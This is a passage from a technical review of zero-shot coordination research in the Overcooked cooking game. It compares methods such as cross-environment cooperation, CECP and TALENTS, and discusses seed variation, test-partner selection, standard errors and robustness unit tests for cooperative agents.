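If unfamiliar states cause most failures in the classic kitchens, an agent might learn to work with new partners by training in many kitchens with only itself as a partner. McKee and colleagues had found that self-play agents trained in more kitchens do better in new ones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training also prepares an agent for new partners, including people, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), trains a single agent by self-play for 3 billion timesteps in computer-generated kitchens.

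The program takes the walls of one of the five classic kitchens, removes everything else, and scatters pots, onions, plates and serving counters along the walls. It makes sure the cooks can reach at least one of each, and sometimes rotates the kitchen 90 degrees. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens and rejects any that match a test kitchen. The agent therefore trains on the floor plans of the classic kitchens, but not on their exact arrangements of objects.

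Jha and colleagues trained six seeds of each method and tested agents with partners from the same method that they had not trained with. The baselines were self-play, FCP and the method of Yan and colleagues, each trained in the test kitchen. CEC, or a version of it fine-tuned with another 100 million steps of self-play in the test kitchen, scored highest in four of the five classic kitchens. Averaged over all five, the fine-tuned version scored significantly higher than self-play and FCP (p < 0.01). In 100 other generated kitchens, FCP and the method of Yan and colleagues scored zero.

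On Counter Circuit, one ordinary self-play agent always went clockwise and another always went anticlockwise, and the two worked badly together. A CEC agent could work with both, and it moved around the kitchen more evenly, spending most of its time near the pots, onions, plates and serving counter.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the summary on Jha and colleagues' project page, "Environment diversity > Partner diversity". The researchers also paired agents from different methods, to rule out a habit shared by all the CEC agents. In those games, CEC did about as well as the population-based agents, without having trained in the test kitchens. The comparison also depends on the strength of the FCP baseline, for which Jha and colleagues list network and training settings but no pool size.

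CEC also does less well when a game has more possible conventions. In a simple test where two agents must stand on two green squares, one each, CEC scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955. When the researchers added a pair of pink squares and rewarded either pair, the agents also had to agree on a colour, and CEC's score fell to 0.404. It still scored higher than FCP (0.251) and self-play (0.083). Training on many layouts had not taught CEC which colour an unfamiliar partner would choose.

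Forty people played with the agents in Coordination Ring and another 40 in Counter Circuit. CEC scored higher than FCP (p < 0.001), but the method of Yan and colleagues scored highest. Participants still rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that follows its partner's lead earns less when the partner plays poorly, which would explain why the ratings don't match the scores.

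Training in varied kitchens doesn't always help agents generalise. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* tested methods that choose the training kitchens automatically, and its agents failed to generalise to new layouts and unfamiliar partners. Jha and colleagues point out that those methods could generate kitchens where it is impossible to make soup. Their own kitchens are always solvable and reuse five familiar floor plans, which makes the problem easier.

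### Varying both

Jha and colleagues also tried combining varied kitchens with varied partners by making the partner act partly at random, as Yan and colleagues do. The average score in the classic kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21, but in the 100 generated kitchens the combined agent scored 58.13, higher than the fine-tuned CEC agents' 41.73. The combined agent seems to have needed more training, since its learning curve reached only half of CEC's reward in the same time.

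Zhang and colleagues' successor to CEC, cross-environment co-play (CECP), worked with a frozen pool instead of random moves. It runs both stages of the usual recipe in generated kitchens. The ego agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's actions.

Zhang and colleagues first used a foraging game in which two agents must stand on the same one of two goals. CEC handled new goal positions, but its score dropped with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP. CEC had similar difficulty with the pink and green squares. The foraging result is the clearest evidence that varied layouts don't replace varied partners when unfamiliar agents have to pick the same option.

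The Overcooked experiments compared CECP with self-play, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE, which rewards the ego agent for identifying its partner. CECP had the highest average score over the five classic kitchens, both with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method and with human proxies. Scores for each kitchen appear only in charts. In a study with 73 people, each playing in one of two kitchens, CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE and CEC. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less likely to get in their way.

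Two features of the design limit what the human result can show. The comparison left out the method of Yan and colleagues, which had outscored CEC with people in the same two kitchens. CECP also used much more computation than CEC. Its six partners and ego agent each trained for 3 billion steps, or 21 billion in total, while a single CEC agent trained for 3 billion. Some of CECP's lead also comes from the prediction task, because scores dropped clearly without it.

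Zhang and colleagues compared small partner populations, with eight agents per method. Their measure of variety is 0 when all members of a population act alike. Averaged over the classic kitchens, it was 0.429 for CoMeDi, 0.336 for MEP, 0.309 for FCP and 0.299 for CECP. CECP's partners were the least varied, yet its ego agents scored highest. In Coordination Ring, one of the two kitchens with human players, variety was 0.245 for CECP's partners and 0.456 for CoMeDi's. Variety among the partners in a given kitchen can't explain CECP's lead, so practice in many kitchens probably matters more.

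The failure of single-kitchen training is the most general result here. It appeared by a wide margin in both studies across 100 generated kitchens, though the studies are not fully independent because they use the same kitchen generator and share two researchers. The human results come from only two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues found the largest losses with strangers in those kitchens, so an agent that copes with unfamiliar states has the most to gain there. Neither human study included Cramped Room or Asymmetric Advantages, where the choice of method may matter much less.

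### TALENTS and Forced Coordination

An agent can also handle varied partners by working out what kind of partner it has and adjusting to it. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* introduces TALENTS, which takes this approach. A generative model learns from recorded games to predict a partner's next actions and groups the partners by strategy. The ego agent then trains with simulated partners from each group and learns a separate adjustment for each group. During a real game, it keeps a weight for every group, raises the weights of groups that predict the partner's actions well, and plays as if the partner belonged to the group with the highest weight.

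After each update, the agent takes a small share of the total weight and spreads it equally over the groups. With a 10% share and three groups weighted 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the new weights are 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1/3 ≈ 0.915 for the first group and about 0.042 for each of the others. No group's weight can fall below 0.033, so the agent can quickly shift weight to a different group. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without this sharing stayed committed to the first partner's strategy and earned clearly less in the second half.

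The tests used four modified kitchens with two recipes, orders that expire and food that can burn. The baselines were GAMMA, the generative method of Liang and colleagues, and a plain best response to the pool. The researchers trained agents with FCP, MEP and preference-driven pools, and tested them with 12 held-out preference-driven partners. Each pool had 12 agents at three checkpoints. The table averages the results over the three kinds of pool.

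| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461.02 | 418.41 | 386.96 |
| Hallway | 688.48 | 376.82 | 231.72 |
| Ring | 547.22 | 454.48 | 90.34 |
| Forced Coordination | 28.26 | 41.10 | 69.70 |

TALENTS did significantly better than the second-best method in three kitchens, but in Forced Coordination the plain best response did significantly better, scoring two and a half times as much as TALENTS. TALENTS may have had an advantage, because its generative model appears to have learned from games among all three kinds of partner, while each best response trained with one pool. That advantage can't explain why TALENTS did worse in Forced Coordination.

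The researchers suspect that Forced Coordination rewards strict roles, and that training for a wide range of partners, including uncooperative ones, makes an agent less reliable in its own role. GAMMA also did worse than the plain best response there, which fits their explanation. Another possibility is that generated partners make more mistakes than the agents they imitate. In the other kitchens, the ego agent can often finish a soup its partner has neglected. In Forced Coordination neither cook can, so a partner that mishandles its half of the job leaves the ego agent with little reward to learn from. The researchers did not test either explanation.

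The researchers also ran a study with 119 people, each of whom played with all three agents in one of three kitchens, including Forced Coordination. TALENTS earned the highest team scores overall (p = 0.003), but they report the kitchens together, so it isn't clear whether people in Forced Coordination also did better with the plain best response. The reversal is also hard to see in the overall average for artificial partners, because scores in that kitchen are so low. If TALENTS had scored zero there, its average would have fallen only from 431 to 424.

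## Random seeds, partner selection and statistical uncertainty

How far to trust a gap between two methods depends on how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training and picked other test partners. Random seeds enter a typical experiment in three places:

- Pool seeds determine which conventions the ego agent can practise with.
- Ego seeds determine what an agent learns from a given pool. Two agents that train with the same partners can still develop different habits.
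- Test-partner seeds determine which conventions the finished agent meets.

A paper that reports "five seeds" may have trained five ego agents with one shared partner pool or with a different pool for each. The difference matters because agents that share a pool all miss the partner behaviors it lacks. In the Rendezvous game of Teiletche and colleagues, four self-play partners in one run all preferred the same landmark. Five ego agents trained with only that pool would probably have had similarly low scores, and the small spread would have made the result look reliable.

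### Whether new seeds give unfamiliar partners

Wang and colleagues argue that new self-play agents make poor test partners because they resemble the agents in the training pool. To check this, they counted events in the agents' games, such as picking up onions and delivering soup, and plotted the agents using principal components analysis, which compresses many counts into a few dimensions. They report that two self-play pools trained with different seeds behaved alike, as did MEP populations that differed in seeds, training settings and network design. The evidence is a plot for two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages, with no numerical measure of similarity.

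Event counts also leave out where the cooks walk. In Counter Circuit, a cook who always goes clockwise and one who always goes anticlockwise might each fetch 30 onions and 10 dishes. Their counts would match, but they would block each other.

Other results suggest that self-play agents from different seeds often do clash. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents per method in each of the five classic kitchens, then paired each agent with a copy of itself and with agents from the other nine runs of the same method. Their own method, state-blocked coordination (SBC), penalises simulated partners for coming close to randomly chosen situations, so they have to find other ways to do the job.

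The table shows how many points each method lost when the partner came from a different seed. The paper gives only the size of each gap, but the table keeps the sign, so a negative number means that agents scored higher with partners from other seeds than with copies of themselves.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
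| Self-play | 66 | 1 | 246 | 190 | 126 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 69 | 3 | 83 | 71 | 83 |
| CEC | 2 | 32 | 28 | 31 | 30 |
| SBC | 1 | 7 | 17 | 33 | 78 |
| FCP | −3 | 19 | −7 | −12 | −4 |
| MEP | −2 | −24 | −1 | −5 | 4 |
| GAMMA | −1 | 0 | 1 | −21 | −8 |

In Counter Circuit, self-play agents averaged 158 points with their own copies and 32 with partners they had not trained with, although Wang and colleagues had found similar behaviour across seeds there. Both findings can be true if each pool contains both clockwise and anticlockwise cooks, because the pools are then alike as groups even though many pairs of individual cooks clash. An ego agent that has practised with a varied pool would then be familiar with a new self-play agent's behaviour, but another self-play agent would not be.

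The size of the self-play gap also varies between studies. Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents per kitchen too, but found losses of 2 points in Cramped Room and 61 in Forced Coordination, compared with 66 and 190 for Kang and colleagues. Kang and colleagues trained their agents three times as long, which may have made the agents' habits more rigid, but the studies probably differ in other ways. Ten seeds can therefore give a good estimate for one training setup that doesn't hold for self-play in general.

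A small gap between an agent's scores with copies and with strangers doesn't mean it plays well. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA's gap was 8 points, but its agents scored 66 with copies and 74 with strangers. SBC's gap was 78, yet it scored 168 with strangers, the highest of the seven methods. The negative gaps are probably mostly noise. For example, FCP's same-seed score in Forced Coordination has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the gap.

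FCP's small gaps may also reflect shared partners. Its pool came from ten self-play agents with three checkpoints each. If all ten ego agents trained with that one pool, they learned from the same partners and were more familiar to one another than "different seeds" suggests. The training times are consistent with a shared pool. FCP took about 3 hours 12 minutes per seed, including building the pool, which is roughly twice the time for a single self-play agent. Building a separate pool for each ego agent would have taken far longer unless the researchers trained its members in parallel.

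FCP had a much larger gap between its scores with copies and with strangers in a game with more conventions. In Multi-Destination Spread, four agents start in the centre of a small grid and score most when each stands on a different goal. There are 24 such assignments of agents to goals. FCP agents scored 987 with copies of themselves and 236 with strangers, while SBC agents scored 982 and 957. If all 24 assignments were equally likely, ten self-play runs would cover about 35% of them, so an FCP agent would meet many assignments it had never practised. It could still succeed by noticing which goal its partners had left free, but FCP agents evidently didn't learn to do this reliably.

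SBC's advantage over the other methods may be somewhat inflated. Kang and colleagues chose its two main settings separately for each kitchen based on scores with different-seed partners, which the final test also measures. Its 141-point lead over the next-best method in Coordination Ring is too large for this to explain easily, but its 20-point lead over FCP in Forced Coordination is less secure. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play scored slightly higher than SBC with different-seed partners (499 to 493), although Kang and colleagues report that SBC scored highest in every kitchen.

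### Choosing test partners from a larger group

Researchers can select test partners with different goals, as ZSC-Eval does, instead of relying on new seeds. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* used a version of ZSC-Eval's selection rule to choose 12 test partners from 24 candidates in a burrito-making game and 12 from 60 in Overcooked.

For the burrito game, the researchers divided nine behaviours, such as washing plates or grilling, into three groups of three. Within each group, they trained a partner for each of the eight combinations of rewards and penalties, which gave 24 partners in total. For Overcooked, they drew 60 sets of rewards based on the events in ZSC-Eval.

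They counted events over five games per pair and divided each count by the highest for that event among the candidates, so that common events would not outweigh rare ones. They then kept the 12 candidates whose best responses had the most varied counts, as measured by the determinant.

There are about 2.7 million ways to choose 12 partners from 24, and about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 12 from 60.

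The rule favours partners whose best responses are active as well as varied. With two kinds of event, best responses with the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while two that are equally specialised but half as active, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), give about 0.06. The rule may therefore leave out partners who do most of the work themselves and leave little for a teammate, although people may well play that way.

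The selection rule is designed to pick partners that call for different responses, so the 12 partners are not a random sample of the candidates. An average over them describes how well an agent does with those 12, and a standard error can't make it an estimate for all possible partners.

### How much information 5,000 games contain

Suppose a method's score varies with a standard deviation of 20 points between ego agents from different seeds, 40 between test partners, and 30 between repeated games by the same pair. These figures are invented, but a spread of 20 points between ego agents is realistic. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, the ten self-play agents' scores with their own copies had standard deviations between 9 and 29 in four of the five kitchens.

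Now take the sample sizes that Wang and colleagues used in most kitchens: five ego agents, 20 test partners and 50 games for each pairing, or 5,000 games in total. If all the games were independent, the standard error of the average would be

√(20² + 40² + 30²) / √5,000 ≈ 0.8 points.

But they aren't independent. Each ego agent plays 1,000 of the games, so if it happens to be a weak one, all 1,000 scores are lower. Each partner plays in 250 games and affects all of those too. To account for this, divide the variance from each source by the number of times the experiment samples that source:

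√(20²/5 + 40²/20 + 30²/5,000) = √(80 + 80 + 0.18) ≈ 12.7 points.

The first calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 points either side of the average. The second gives about 25 points either side, which is more than one soup is worth.

If the researcher only wants to know how the method does with those 20 partners, the choice of partners no longer adds uncertainty and the standard error falls to √(80 + 0.18), or about 9.0. This is the more natural question when a rule picked the partners for their variety. The standard error is still more than ten times the one calculated from the number of games, because there are only five ego agents.

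The table shows what different designs would achieve if the results should also apply to new partners of the same kind.

| Ego agents | Partners | Games per pairing | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 5,000 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 500 | 50,000 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 | 10,000 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 10,000 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 10.0 |

Ten times as many games would make almost no difference to precision, but 20 ego agents would give a more precise result with fewer than half the games. Most studies stop at about five ego agents, probably because they can take hours or days to train, while games take little compute to simulate. The Hanabi comparison of pool sizes used four ego agents.

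The true uncertainty could be larger for two reasons. Particular ego agents may suit particular partners, but this adds little here because there are 100 pairings. With a standard deviation of 30 points between pairings, the standard error would rise only to 13.0. The training pool can matter much more. Suppose that scores vary between training pools with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error would be 15.5 if each ego agent had its own pool and 23.7 if all five shared one. The extra uncertainty from a shared pool would not be visible in the results, because the pool would shift all five agents' scores together.

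Wang and colleagues recommend reporting 95% confidence intervals and cite a guide to the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the average. The width of the interval depends on what the researcher resamples. Resampling individual games would reproduce the interval of ±1.5 points, while resampling whole ego agents and whole partners would give one much closer to ±25 points.

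Their football experiment had many more games than independent units. Each ego agent played ten games with each of 168 combinations of partners, 1,680 in total, but all the combinations came from six partners, and each method had three ego agents.

### Testing two methods with the same partners

A comparison of two methods can be more precise than two separate estimates if both methods face the same partners. A partner that cooks badly lowers both scores, so its effect cancels out in the difference between them.

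In the invented example, if each method were tested with its own 20 partners, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 17.9 points. If both were tested with the same 20, and each partner shifted both scores by the same amount, the standard error would be 12.7 points. The remaining uncertainty would come almost entirely from the ego agents, which differ between the methods.

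The partial-observability study uses this approach to test how much agents lose when they can't see the whole kitchen. The researchers trained new agents with a full view and tested them with the same 12 partners, because partners with different preferences also differ in skill. The study's method scored 256.2 with a full view and 249.0 with a limited one. GOAT, a rival method that trains with partners generated to be difficult, scored 103.0 with a full view and 165.5 with a limited one. The researchers suspect that partners with a limited view behave in ways the full-view agents never encountered in training, such as searching or waiting. The paper gives a standard error for each score but not for the differences, so readers can't tell how much precision the shared partners added.

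Testing both methods with the same partners does less to reduce the uncertainty in their comparison when a partner suits one method and not the other (an interaction between method and partner). Teiletche and colleagues' four scripted Overcooked partners are an extreme case, since two suited CoMeDi and two suited PopGen. PopGen's lead ranged from −88 to 260 points across these partners, so its average lead of about 35 has a standard error of about 79 from the choice of partners alone. This doesn't include PopGen's large variation between runs.

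The correlation between the two methods' scores across partners determines how much of the benefit remains. The table continues the invented example, in which each method's scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across partners.

| Test partners | Correlation between the methods' scores | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each method | – | 17.9 |
| Same | 1 | 12.7 |
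| Same | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Same | 0 | 17.9 |
| Same | −0.5 | 20.0 |

If two methods' scores are uncorrelated across partners, testing both methods with the same partners compares them no more precisely than using different partners, and if the scores are negatively correlated, the comparison is less precise. The gap between methods seems likely to vary by partner, because methods build their training pools differently and so prepare agents for different partners. A lead that depends on a few partners is less likely to carry over to new ones.

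If the claim covers only the 20 partners tested, the standard error is 12.7 whatever the correlation. But a strong interaction may not show in the average, so it helps to publish scores for each partner, as Teiletche and colleagues did.

### Failures that an average hides

Even a precise average can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose an agent scores 200 points in 99% of games and freezes, scoring nothing, in the other 1%. Its average is 198, so it looks better than an agent that always scores 190. The failures lower its average by only 2 points, far less than the uncertainty in the earlier example. A test of 50 games would miss them about 60% of the time, but about 100 would occur over 10,000 games with real users.

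In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried testing agents with human partners, but people's play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to draw conclusions. So they used unit tests, which software engineers use to check how a program handles particular inputs. Each test puts the agent in an Overcooked situation where the right behaviour is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent does it within a time limit.

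The tests fall into three groups:

- **Unusual states.** A finished soup is sitting on a counter, for example, or the agent is holding an object that it doesn't need. The right action is about the same whoever the partner is.
- **Unusual partners.** The agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, and should move out of the way.
- **Unusual partners that the agent can recognise only from memory.** The partner has stopped moving or is acting at random, and the agent should take over its jobs.

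The researchers made several versions of each situation, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because a trained agent's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter. They also watched trained agents and played with them to find more weaknesses.

None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. Training agents in more varied situations, for example by starting games from moments in recorded human play, raised their pass rate but lowered their average reward in the validation games. A researcher who looked only at average reward would have rejected a change that made the agents more robust.

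Knott and colleagues also ran the tests on a hand-designed planning agent to check that the tests were reasonable. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those with unusual partners and, despite having almost no memory, 75% of the memory tests. This supports the researchers' view that the tests reward sensible play, but the last result also means that many of the memory tests don't require memory.

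ZSC-Eval's summary statistics could miss failures that appear only in the lowest quarter of the ratios. BR-Prox leaves out that quarter, and so does the interquartile range that Wang and colleagues recommend showing alongside it.

Unit tests cover only situations that the researchers thought of or came across, and Knott and colleagues left out those where the right action was debatable. The tests also don't measure how often each situation arises, so a pass rate can't be converted into an expected score with real partners.
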